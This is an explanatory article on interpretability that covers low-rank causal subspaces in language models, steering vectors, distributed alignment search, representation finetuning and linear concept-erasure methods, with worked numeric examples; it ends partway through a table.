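# What interventions on activations show about low-rank causal subspaces for concepts

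## What a low-rank causal subspace is and what would show that one exists

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers called an activation. In a language model, the activation at one layer and one position in the text usually has several hundred to several thousand entries. It is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Interpretability researchers want to know where in this space a network represents a concept such as grammatical number, sentiment or the truth of a statement. A common answer is that the concept occupies a few dimensions, and that the network uses those dimensions to produce its output. Such a set of dimensions is called a low-rank causal subspace. Researchers usually look for evidence of one by intervening on the activation. They change it along those dimensions while the network runs and check whether the output changes as expected for that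 concept.

### Activations, directions and subspaces

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps a running vector at each position, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer ℓ computes

h′_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn(h_(ℓ−1)), and then h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP(h′_ℓ).

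The attention step (Attn) moves information between positions in the text, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the stream, where it stays available to later layers, so the stream is a convenient place to intervene. No operation in the stream singles out individual entries, so researchers have no reason to expect one entry per concept and look for directions instead.

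A direction is a vector v of length one. The dot product v·h measures how far the activation h extends along v. A subspace consists of all linear combinations of a set of directions, and its rank is the number of linearly independent directions in that set. If the columns of a matrix V are k directions at right angles to each other, then P = VVᵀ projects onto their subspace. For a single direction, P = vvᵀ. The vector Ph is the part of h inside the subspace, and (I − P)h is the rest, where I is the identity matrix.

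### The linear representation hypothesis

The search for such subspaces rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. An early hint came in 2013 from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if a single vector encoded gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularizing the term. Under the hypothesis, an activation is approximately a weighted sum, h ≈ b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …, where each v is a direction with a meaning and each α measures how strongly that meaning is present. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) uses this form and notes that one human concept may correspond to several directions.

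The strong version of the hypothesis is that all the features a network uses are linear directions. Counterexamples have refuted it; some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is that some features are linear directions. It has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues point out that hardly any result could refute it, since finding a nonlinear feature doesn't rule out that others are linear. They want researchers to specify the model, layer, concept and data for every claim. Their example is a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes, small classifiers trained on the activations, distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when researchers redefined the concept as "my stone" against "your stone".

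The linear subspace hypothesis, described in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023), is the stronger claim that all the information about a concept lies in one linear subspace. Finding a direction that works does not establish this, because the rest of the activation may carry the same information. An activation may also contain information that later layers do not use. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation, which probes test, from using it, which requires an intervention to test.

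### Three interventions in one notation

Researchers intervene on a subspace in three main ways.

Adding replaces h with h + αv, so every input gets the same shift. The vector αv is a steering vector, and the number α sets its strength.

Erasing replaces h with (I − P)h. This removes whatever the activation had in the subspace and leaves zero there.

Swapping, or an interchange intervention, takes two inputs, a base and a source. The network runs on the base, but the part of its activation in the subspace comes from the source: (I − P)h_base + P h_source. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the subspace by gradient descent so that the swap changes the output as changing a hypothesised variable would. The paper describes the swap as rotating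 both activations, exchanging the first k coordinates and rotating back. A short note, *What is DAS doing?*, explains why this is equivalent to the formula above.

A two-dimensional example shows how the operations differ. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), and let the base activation be (1, 2) and the source activation be (3, −1). The base has a component of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 along v, and the source has a component of 1.0. The base also has a component of 0.4 along (−0.8, 0.6), the direction perpendicular to v.

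| Operation | Resulting activation | Along v | At right angles to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Add 2v | (2.2, 3.6) | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Erase | (−0.32, 0.24) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Swap in the source | (0.28, 1.04) | 1.0 | 0.4 |

All three interventions change only the activation's component along v. They replace it with a shifted value, with zero, or with the value the network computed for another input. Even a swapped value can create a combination that never occurs in ordinary use, because the component at right angles to v was −3.0 in the source but is 0.4 in the base.

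In each case, the method determines the rank. A single steering vector changes activations along one direction, however many directions the network uses. The rank of an erasure is the rank of the P that the researcher or algorithm selects. In DAS, the researcher chooses the subspace dimension k before training.

### Six claims about one subspace

Suppose that one of these interventions works. At least six different claims are then in play:

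- A probe can read the concept from the subspace.
- Changing the subspace alone is sufficient to change the behaviour as the concept predicts.
- The subspace is necessary: without it the behaviour fails.
- When the network processes an ordinary input, the concept's influence on the output passes through the subspace.
- No smaller subspace would do.
- No other subspace would do.

Papers often conflate these. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, graded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half can be read more strongly than the evidence supports.

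Being able to read a concept along a direction is weak evidence that the direction affects the output. In the example above, suppose that later layers respond only to the coordinate along (−0.8, 0.6). Even if a probe reads the concept perfectly along v, none of the three interventions changes the output, because all of them leave that coordinate at 0.4. The direction v is then in the null space of the later computation, which is the set of directions along which a change has no effect on the output.

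When a network holds a concept in two places, one of them can be sufficient for a behavior but not necessary, or necessary but not sufficient. If a later layer produces a plural verb whenever either of two coordinates is high, raising one coordinate produces the plural, but erasing one does not remove it. If both coordinates must be high, erasing one removes the plural, but raising only one does not produce it. Experimental papers tend to use both words more loosely. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) counts a set of features as sufficient if activating its direction improves a model's reasoning in one language, and as necessary if suppressing it harms reasoning in another. It states explicitly that neither result amounts to logical sufficiency or necessity.

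A claim that a subspace is necessary also has to specify what it is necessary for. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the subspace that separates correct from incorrect answers. When they erased it in five models, detection of correct answers fell to chance. This supports their conclusion that the subspace is necessary for detection, but here a probe does the detecting. Testing whether the models' own answers get worse without the subspace requires a separate measurement.

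The claim about ordinary computation is the easiest to miss, because an intervention can produce exactly the expected output even when that claim is false. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example. The base and source activations differ by 1 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second, and the output depends only on the second. Copying the whole source activation therefore leaves the output unchanged, but swapping only the part along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, moves the activation by (0.5, 0.5) and so changes the output by 0.5.

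Comparing the swap with a copy of the whole activation exposes that case, but not every case. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives an example in which the output is h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄. On ordinary inputs h₁ and h₂ are equal, so they cancel and only h₃ and h₄ affect the output. A base of (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and a source of (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Swapping h₂ alone produces (1, 3, 1, 1), whose output is −1, the same as the source's. A researcher would score this as a perfect success, even though the influence of h₂ always cancels on ordinary inputs. Swapping h₁ and h₂ together produces (3, 3, 1, 1), whose output is 1, the same as the base's. So a swap can succeed on one direction and fail on a plane that contains it.

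A successful swap also doesn't show that a subspace is the only one that works. In the earlier example, the two activations differ only in the first coordinate. If the output is the sum of both coordinates, a swap along the first axis changes it by 1, and so does a swap along the diagonal, 45 degrees away. Both match the effect of copying the whole activation, so the size of the effect gives no reason to prefer either. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that a well-known direction that steers language models towards or away from refusing a request isn't necessarily the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. There are also theoretical limits on how far interventions alone can narrow down the candidates.

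### What success and failure at a given rank show

For a given model, layer, set of test inputs, effect and success threshold, let r* be the smallest rank at which some subspace meets the threshold. Finding a working subspace of rank r shows only that r* ≤ r, and this upper bound can be very loose. Geiger and colleagues trained DAS on a language model with 768-dimensional activations, looking for a variable that records whether one word entails another. At the best layer, they got perfect scores with 64, 128 and 256 dimensions. The bound from the 256-dimensional subspace was therefore loose, since 64 dimensions were enough, and the success at 64 doesn't show whether fewer would also work.

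Trying many ranks tightens the bound. Cho and colleagues ran DAS at nine ranks from 1 to 32 in five models. The score peaked at one dimension in GPT-2 Large, at three in each of three larger models and at five in GPT-2. They conclude that the causal effect fits in at most five dimensions for those models at the layer tested. They base this on DAS alone, because their steering experiment added one direction and their erasure could succeed by removing one, so neither could distinguish a one-dimensional mechanism from an eight-dimensional one. In four of the five models, the score was lower at 32 dimensions than at the peak (0.735 against 0.762 in GPT-2, where 0.5 is chance). A 32-dimensional subspace can contain the five-dimensional one, so the drop may come from a harder search or from unrelated information that a larger swap brings along.

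Even an exact value of r* would describe only the tested effect on the tested inputs, and the network may use more dimensions. For a single pair of inputs, rank one always reproduces the full effect, in any network and for any concept, because a swap along the direction in which the two activations differ turns the base activation into the source activation. In the worked example the difference is (2, −3), and a swap along that direction takes (1, 2) to (3, −1). With n pairs, rank n is always enough. A low rank is therefore informative only when one subspace works for many pairs that differ in varied ways, preferably pairs that were not used to choose it. The pairs must also cover the concept's different values. If a model arranges the days in a circle, which needs two dimensions, an experiment that only ever exchanged Monday for Thursday could still succeed at rank one.

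A coarse measure of behaviour lowers r* further. If success means only that the model switches from one answer to another, pushing the activations along one direction may be enough, whatever else the network computes about the concept.

A failed search for a causal subspace of rank r is weaker evidence than a successful one, because showing that r* is greater than r requires ruling out every subspace of rank r, and a search tries only some of them. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that outputs "true" when both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units are h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and the output is "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. If h₁ stood for the first input, copying h₁ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) would yield "true", but the sum is 1.54, so the output is "false". If the axes are rotated by 20 degrees, each axis holds exactly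 one input, and the same swap along the rotated axis gives a sum of 1.88 and the output "true". Both swaps have rank one, but the first fails because it is limited to an individual neuron. Geiger and colleagues call the negative conclusion it suggests "spurious".

Something similar happens in real language models. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) examines how a model chooses between the value something has in one setting, such as a painting, and its value in another. In Qwen2.5-3B, directions built by hand, including the difference between average activations, flipped the choice no more often than a baseline of about 0.58. DAS learned a subspace of rank one or two that reached at least 0.9 from every random starting point. In two other model families, Pythia and Falcon3, a single learned direction was enough. Someone who tested only the hand-built directions would have wrongly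 concluded that one dimension cannot control the choice in those two families.

Learned searches can also fail to find a subspace that exists. The outcome depends on the objective, the training pairs and the starting point, and Geiger and colleagues report the best of three runs for each setting. A failure at rank r is stronger evidence that no such subspace exists when many starting points and several objectives all fail, and stronger still if the same procedure can recover a rank-r subspace deliberately built into a network.

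## What adding a vector shows about dimension

Adding a steering vector is the simplest of the three interventions. A steering vector has rank one by construction, so finding one that makes a language model more formal or more honest does not show that the model represents formality or honesty along one direction. How much the result shows about the model depends on which other vectors would also have worked and on how many inputs the vector works for.

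### Why a difference of means has rank one

To build a steering vector, researchers run the model on inputs that express a concept and on inputs that don't. They record the activations at one layer, average each group and subtract:

v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it).

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) use contrastive activation addition, a common version of this method. Each training example is a question with two possible answers, one that fits the target behaviour and one that doesn't. They average the difference between the activations at the two answer tokens over all the examples to get a vector v, then add αv at the same layer on new inputs.

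Averaging activations gives a single vector, however the activations are arranged. Suppose a network stores the four compass points in a plane, with north at (0, 1), east at (1, 0), south at (0, −1) and west at (−1, 0), and a later layer picks the nearest point. Subtracting the mean of the other three points, (0, −1/3), from north gives the steering vector (0, 4/3). Adding it moves south to (0, 1/3), east to (1, 4/3) and west to (−1, 4/3), all of which are nearest to north. The vector works on every input, even though the network needs two dimensions to tell the four points apart. Detecting the second dimension requires also building a vector for east or west.

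The difference-in-means method can also return a direction when no direction would help. If half the examples with the concept lie at (1, 0) and half at (−1, 0), and those without it lie at (0, 0), both means are zero. In a finite sample, noise leaves a small difference between the means, and scaling up that difference gives a vector that looks like any other steering vector.

A working vector shows that r* ≤ 1, in the notation of the previous section. Researchers have found such vectors for concepts including refusal, truthfulness and sentiment.

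### Learned interventions at a chosen rank

Instead of averaging activations, researchers can train an intervention. In representation finetuning (ReFT), they leave the model's weights alone and learn a small edit to its activations. The low-rank version, LoReFT, replaces h with

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh),

where R has r rows of length one at right angles to each other. Rh reads the activation's r coordinates in a subspace, Wh + b computes new values for them, and the edit puts the new values in place of the old. Training finds R, W and b, but the researcher chooses r beforehand.

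*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a related rank-one method, ReFT-r1, and a benchmark for comparing ways to control a model. ReFT-r1 learns a single vector w. During training, it measures the concept at each token as the dot product h·w, where h is the token's activation, and sets negative values to zero. It then averages the k largest values in the text and adds w, multiplied by that average, to every activation. Training adjusts w to make text containing the concept more probable and penalises values outside the top k. At test time, researchers add αw, as with any other steering vector.

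The benchmark covers 500 concepts, with 144 training examples for each, at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two of Google's open models. A language model gave every response three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. For the steering methods, Wu and colleagues chose the strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. They also measured how well most of the methods detect a concept, as the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it.

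| Method | What it changes | Steering (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Activations, within r dimensions | 0.741 | – |
| Full finetuning (smaller model only) | All weights | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | Weights, by a low-rank update | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one direction | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | Activations, along one direction | 0.239 | 0.942 |
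| Linear probe | Activations, along one direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | Activations, along one direction | 0.026 | 0.912 |

The last four methods all add one vector at test time, yet their steering scores range from 0.026 to 0.543. As with the hand-built directions in the previous section, a difference of means that steers badly is weak evidence that a concept needs more than one direction. Detection is a poor guide to steering, since the probe detects concepts as well as ReFT-r1 does but has less than a fifth of its steering score.

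LoReFT's lead over ReFT-r1 doesn't show that concepts need more than one dimension, because the two methods differ in more than rank. LoReFT computes its edit from the activation, so different inputs get different changes, whereas ReFT-r1 gives every input the same shift at test time. The lead also varies by model and layer, from 0.07 at layer 10 of the smaller model to 0.36 at layer 31 of the larger one. One could test the effect of rank by training a single method at several ranks and keeping everything else the same.

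Whether one direction is enough also depends on the threshold for success. At layer 10 of the smaller model, ReFT-r1, a rank-one edit, scored 0.633, close to the 0.698 that prompting for the concept achieved. At layer 20 of the larger model, the scores were 0.630 and 1.075. One direction therefore meets a threshold of 0.6 in both cases but falls well short of prompting in the larger model.

### What the null space adds

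If many different vectors steer a model equally well, none of them has a special claim to be the concept's direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is the normal situation. Let J be the matrix that converts small changes in the activation into changes in the logits, the scores from which the model picks its next token. Adding αv then changes the logits by about αJv. If n lies in the null space of J, so that Jn = 0, then

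J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv,

and v + n has the same effect as v. In their smallest example, the activation has three entries and the output depends on the first two, so adding any multiple of (0, 0, 1) to a steering vector makes no difference.

In a language model the null space may be very large. Venkatesh and Kurapath report that J has an effective rank of 57 in Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, and 139 in Qwen2.5-3B, whose activations have 2,048. Effective rank leaves out directions whose influence is small compared with the strongest one. By this count, well over 90% of the dimensions in each model have little or no effect on the logits.

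They also argue that multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix A, and the next layer's weights by its inverse, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged but turns v into Av. This is true, but it compares vectors in two networks with different weights. In a single network, v and Av generally have different effects, so only the null-space argument applies to steering a given model.

The null-space argument shows that behaviour alone does not identify a unique steering vector, but the concept may still take only one dimension. Suppose that a model's formality depends on the activation h only through the dot product w·h. If h has 4,096 entries, the null space for formality has 4,095 dimensions. Infinitely many vectors v steer equally well, because the effect of adding v depends only on w·v, yet formality depends on just one direction. The number of dimensions that matter is therefore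 the total number minus the dimension of the null space.

The same example shows how two successful vectors can point in very different directions. If w = (1, 0), the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) have identical effects, although their cosine similarity is −0.6. Venkatesh and Kurapath extracted vectors by two methods and found similar effects, although the cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. The vectors may share one effective direction, or they may both do very little.

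J also depends on the input, so n is harmless on every prompt only if it lies in the null space for every prompt. If those null spaces were unrelated, 15 prompts could be enough to rule out every such n in the Qwen model and 72 in the Llama model, since 15 × 139 is more than 2,048 and 72 × 57 is more than 4,096. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect different prompts to share most of their null space, in which case more prompts would not rule out every such n. The linear formula also holds only for small changes, and researchers often steer with large ones.

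Their main experiment covers formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in the same two models. For each trait, they built v from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as requests for a professional email and for a text to a friend. They then added a random vector at right angles to v and compared the text the model wrote with and without this addition. The mean effect differences were about 0.12 to 0.13, which they regard as negligible.

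This is weaker support for the theorem than it seems, because a random vector at right angles to v need not lie in the null space. The random vector also had length 1, and the paper does not report the length of v. If v has length 10, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles turns it by less than six degrees, which nobody would expect to change the text much. The first version of the paper scaled the added vector n so that v + n stayed about as long as v. Since |v + n|² = |v|² + |n|² for vectors at right angles, n must then be short compared with v.

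Their measurements with a longer random vector are more informative. When it was as long as v, it moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as v did. A vector in the null space would not have moved them at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that a random vector may have as large an effect as v but pushes the trait in no consistent direction, which reasonably explains why the trait scores barely changed. But this replaces the theorem's claim, that v and v + n produce the same output, with the weaker claim that they produce different outputs with similar trait scores. A model with a single formality direction would behave the same way, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/64 with any given direction.

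A small gap between v and v + n means little if v itself barely changes the text. This may have been the case for Qwen's formality score. Earlier versions of the paper describe a gap of 0.022 in that score, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a deviation of less than 2.5%, which implies a score of at least 0.88. If the text scored about that high without steering, no vector had much room to raise it. Those versions also set a standard for equivalence in advance, a gap of less than 0.2 standard deviations between the average scores. All 24 combinations of model, trait and type of prompt missed that standard, with gaps from 0.21 to 0.63.

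Venkatesh and Kurapath list assumptions that would make a steering vector unique, such as sparsity or independence between traits, but their experiments don't test whether any of these hold in language models.

### More than 800 orthogonal vectors for writing code

Random additions to v are a mild test, because most of the original vector survives. In 2024, researchers ran a more demanding test on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model with 2,048-dimensional activations. They started with a vector of length 7 that made the model answer in Python code when added at layer 8, even if the question was unrelated to programming. They then used gradient descent to look for a second vector, at right angles to the first, that produced nearly the same activations at layer 16. They repeated the search, requiring each new vector to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of the vectors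 made the model write code. With vectors found later in the sequence, the model mostly refused the test request, as it did without steering.

A single effective direction could account for all 800 vectors, so their being at right angles to one another doesn't show that writing code occupies at least 800 dimensions. In a plane, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles but have the same first coordinate, so both work equally well if only that coordinate matters. The same construction works in any number of dimensions, so 800 vectors can all be at right angles to one another and still each have a component of exactly 1 along one chosen direction, as long as each is √800 ≈ 28 units long.

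If only a single direction matters, the new vectors should have to be longer than the original to produce code. They were longer, at about 20 units compared with 7, and the ones the researchers tried no longer produced code when scaled down to length 7. Among 800 orthogonal vectors of length 20, the typical component along the effective direction is at most 20/√800 ≈ 0.7. If that is enough to produce code, a vector along that direction should need a length of only about 0.7, a tenth of the original's. Searching for the shortest vector that works would test this.

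The average of the first 20 vectors led to a refusal, which counts against the simplest form of this account. If each vector works because of its component along one direction, the average should work about as well, since its component along that direction is the average of theirs. Averages did produce code when the researchers restored the length lost in averaging by multiplying them by √n, where n is the number of vectors averaged. So a vector's length matters as well as its component along one fixed direction.

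A nonlinear response could explain this. Suppose that the tendency to write code grows with the squared length of the added vector's component in some large subspace. Any direction in that subspace would then work. The average of n orthogonal vectors of equal length has only 1/n of each one's squared length, so it would fail, and multiplying it by √n would restore the effect. On this account, many directions at layer 8 affect the output, and the layers above turn them all into nearly the same result. A follow-up check found that layer 16 activations were very similar under different code vectors and much less similar under random ones. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search selected the code vectors for producing it.

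Neither account shows how many dimensions the model uses when a user simply asks for code. Vectors three times as long as the original may produce activations that no ordinary input would, and a direction that has an effect there may play no part in normal use. Researchers could test this by recording activations while the model writes code without steering and checking how many of the 800 directions vary with the task.

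### Why the same vector helps on one input and backfires on another

The evidence so far concerns different vectors with the same effect. The reverse also happens, when a single vector has different effects on different inputs. Suppose that m measures how strongly the model prefers the target answer. For a small shift,

m(h + αv) − m(h) ≈ α g(h)·v,

where g(h) is the gradient of m at h, the direction in which m rises fastest. If later layers read the concept through one fixed linear formula, g would be the same for every input, and so would the effect of v. Variation in the effect therefore shows how far the model departs from that picture.

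Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on 40 datasets, most of them about a chat model's personality and attitudes, in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They varied the vector's multiplier α from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how steeply the preference for the target answer changed with α on each input. The slopes varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, almost half the inputs had a negative slope, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the target behaviour. The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models.

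Part of this variation comes from the answer labels, such as A and B, because a vector may move the model towards a label as well as towards a behaviour. For example, if a vector adds 0.5 for the right behaviour and 1 for the letter A, the total is 1.5 when A is the target answer and −0.5 when B is. Half the inputs then move the wrong way, even though the vector carries the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training data, which should cancel most of this effect, but they still found that models were easier to steer towards one label than the other. The labels explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

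Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the causes in 36 of these behaviour datasets, using the same Llama model. Steering moved about a third of all samples the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between datasets. They built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, with and without instructions or worked examples. Vectors built from the same data had cosines with one another ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, yet on average all seven kinds moved the model in the intended direction by similar amounts. This is better evidence that many vectors are interchangeable than the random perturbations provide, because the vectors are full-length, come from realistic procedures and were each compared with the unsteered model. The result would also be expected if the vectors shared a useful component and differed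 in parts that matter little.

Two measurements on the training data predicted which datasets steering would work well on. One was how closely the differences between paired activations pointed in the same direction as their mean. The other was how cleanly the activations with and without the behaviour separated along the steering vector. In datasets where steering worked badly, many of the individual differences were almost at right angles to the vector. In a master's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that a fixed shift is too simple to capture behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly.

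That may be right, but the differences could also agree poorly for other reasons. Suppose that each difference is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and an unrelated part of length 3 that varies from prompt to prompt. Its cosine with the shared direction is then only 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, although the behaviour takes one dimension. Tan and colleagues suggest another possibility, that some datasets mix several behaviours that the model treats as separate. Such a dataset would need several directions even if each behaviour needed only one. Comparing the differences with their mean can't distinguish these explanations, but looking at how they spread around the mean would help. A few extra dimensions of the behaviour would produce large variation in a few directions, while unrelated detail would spread the variation over many.

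More recent work suggests that a vector may also fail because of where researchers add it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an intermediate activation to see which token ranks highest. Billa measured how often that token was the correct answer in 24 sets of prompts, each about a concept with two possible answers. Across five models, a concept's best score at any layer predicted how well a difference of means could steer it, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. In Llama-8B, the vector for a continent raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77, while vectors for parity (whether a number is odd or even) typically raised it by less than 0.01. Even in the largest Pythia model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, Billa could steer only 9 of 23 concepts.

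Some of the failures occurred at layers where a probe could already identify the answer. On prompts that continue a sequence, such as days of the week, a small neural network probe trained on Gemma-2-2B's activations identified the right token 91% of the time at layer 5. The logit lens found nothing before layer 18, and steering near the middle of the model had almost no effect. Billa concludes that the middle layers represent the concept in a nonlinear form that a difference of means cannot capture.

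A linear representation could also explain these measurements, and more simply. The logit lens tests only the linear readout that the model uses at its last layer. It would miss a concept that lies along a single direction at layer 5 if later layers rotate that direction into line with the output. The trained probe may also have learned some answers that the model doesn't have. It reached 100% on geography prompts, although the model answers only 60% of them correctly. A linear probe trained on the same layers would help distinguish a nonlinear representation from a linear one that is not yet aligned with the output.

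## What erasing a subspace shows about dimension

Erasing a subspace tests whether a model's behaviour depends on it, whereas adding a vector tests whether one direction is enough to shift that behaviour. Researchers remove part of each activation, check that a probe can no longer detect the concept, and then measure how much worse the model does. The number of dimensions they have to remove depends largely on how a method defines erasure and picks directions, so it is not a direct measurement of how many dimensions the concept occupies. For example, to erase gender from the GloVe word vectors, different methods remove one dimension, two, dozens or 175.

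### Removing one probe after another

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear probe to predict the concept, then removes the direction of the probe's weights from every activation, which makes that probe useless. It repeats this with a new probe on what remains until no new linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label, a state called linear guardedness. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension, so the rank of the removed subspace is the number of rounds needed to reach that state.

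Ravfogel and colleagues' main test used GloVe vectors for 7,500 male-associated, 7,500 female-associated and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier distinguished male from female words with 100% accuracy before erasure and 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds of erasure. They concluded that the gender subspace spans "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

The labelling method makes this conclusion doubtful. Each word's label depends only on how far its vector extends along one direction, the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", so that direction is enough to determine the label. Many other directions also predict the label because they correlate with the he–she direction across the vocabulary. INLP removes these directions one after another, so the number it removes reflects how widespread the correlations are.

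### Choosing the rank in advance

In relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE), the researcher picks the rank k before training. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set up a game between a linear probe with weights θ and a projection P of rank k:

min over θ, max over P, of the total loss ℓ(y, θ·(I − P)h).

The probe is trained to predict the label y from the erased activation, and the projection is trained to maximise the probe's loss. Rank-k projections are hard to search directly, so the algorithm searches a larger, convex set that contains them, alternating gradient steps for the probe and the projection. The paper recommends the smallest k that maximises the probe's loss, and illustrates the method by removing gender from GloVe vectors with k = 1. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), which extends the method to nonlinear probes, assumes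 that the concept subspace is one-dimensional.

The RLACE paper also proves that INLP can remove more directions than necessary. Suppose the concept is a number y, the probe is a linear regression, and the rows of X are the activations. Removing the single direction Xᵀy, the covariance between activations and target, leaves a linear regression unable to predict y. INLP instead removes the direction of the best regression weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. This direction predicts y best, but a regression can generally still predict y from the remaining directions, so INLP has to remove more.

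### Why LEACE removes one dimension for a binary concept

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly which directions an erasure has to remove. They prove that three conditions are equivalent:

- No linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy.
- Every class has the same mean activation.
- Every entry of the activation has zero covariance with every class label.

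When all the class means are equal, a linear probe can't beat a constant guess under a convex loss. The probe's average output for a class equals its output at the class mean, and its average loss over the class is at least the loss at that average output. Equal means make that output the same for every class, so always guessing it does at least as well. If the means differ, a probe trained with cross-entropy can use the difference to do better.

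An edit that replaces h with Ah + b achieves linear guardedness exactly when AΣ_XZ = 0, where Σ_XZ is the matrix of covariances between activations and labels. It has one column per class. If class j makes up a share p_j of the data and has mean activation μ_j, and μ is the overall mean, column j is

p_j(μ_j − μ).

The columns add up to zero, because the weighted average of the class means is the overall mean. At most k − 1 of the k columns are therefore linearly independent, so removing k − 1 dimensions is enough. An edit can't have a lower rank than Σ_XZ, because it has to remove every column. With two classes, both columns lie along μ₁ − μ₀, the difference of means, so the rank is one.

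LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the edit that satisfies this condition while changing the activations as little as possible on average. Its rank follows from the number of labels and the decision to guard only against linear probes. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) applied LEACE to gender with three values in GloVe, and it removed two of 300 dimensions. For gender with two values in biographies encoded by BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, it removed one of 768. An untrained network would usually give the same ranks, so a rank of one for a binary concept is not a finding about the model.

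A rank well below k − 1 would be more informative. There are seven days of the week, so erasing the day could take up to six dimensions, but if the mean activations for the days lie on a circle, it takes only two. Sampling noise usually moves the estimated means slightly out of the plane and raises the rank to six, so researchers would have to check whether two directions account for nearly all of the variation between the means. This would show how the model arranges the days, but not whether it uses that arrangement.

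### Why an erasure count depends on the coordinates

Researchers still use INLP-style counts to measure dimension. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, cite a 2026 analysis of video models in which Joseph and colleagues counted how many probes they could train before accuracy fell to chance. Jin and colleagues prove that such a count can change even when the concept and all the information about it stay the same.

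Their example has two independent standard normal variables, S and N. The label is the sign of S, and the activation is

X = (S + aN, N).

At a = 0, the activation is (S, N). The best linear probe reads the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves only N, so the count is one.

At a = 1, the activation is (S + N, N). It contains the same information, since subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers S, and the next layer's weights could do this. The best linear probe now has weights proportional to (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves only the activation's component along (1, 1), which is proportional to

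(S + N) + N = S + 2N.

This has variance 1 + 4 = 5, so its correlation with S is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, and a second probe can still predict the label better than chance. Removing the second probe's direction leaves nothing, and the count is two.

A single rank-one edit would have been enough. The mean activations for the two labels differ only in the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero gives (0, N) and LEACE gives (N, N), neither of which contains any trace of S. LEACE changes the activation by S, with a mean square of 1, whereas zeroing the first coordinate changes it by S + N, with a mean square of 2. LEACE achieves the smaller change with an oblique projection, which measures S along one direction, (1, −1), and subtracts it along another, (1, 0).

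Jin and colleagues distinguish five quantities that researchers call the dimension of a concept. Only the erasure count changes in this example.

| Quantity | What it counts | a = 0 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating dimension | Underlying variables that determine the label | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient linear dimension | Fewest linear readouts that keep all information about the label | 1 | 1 |
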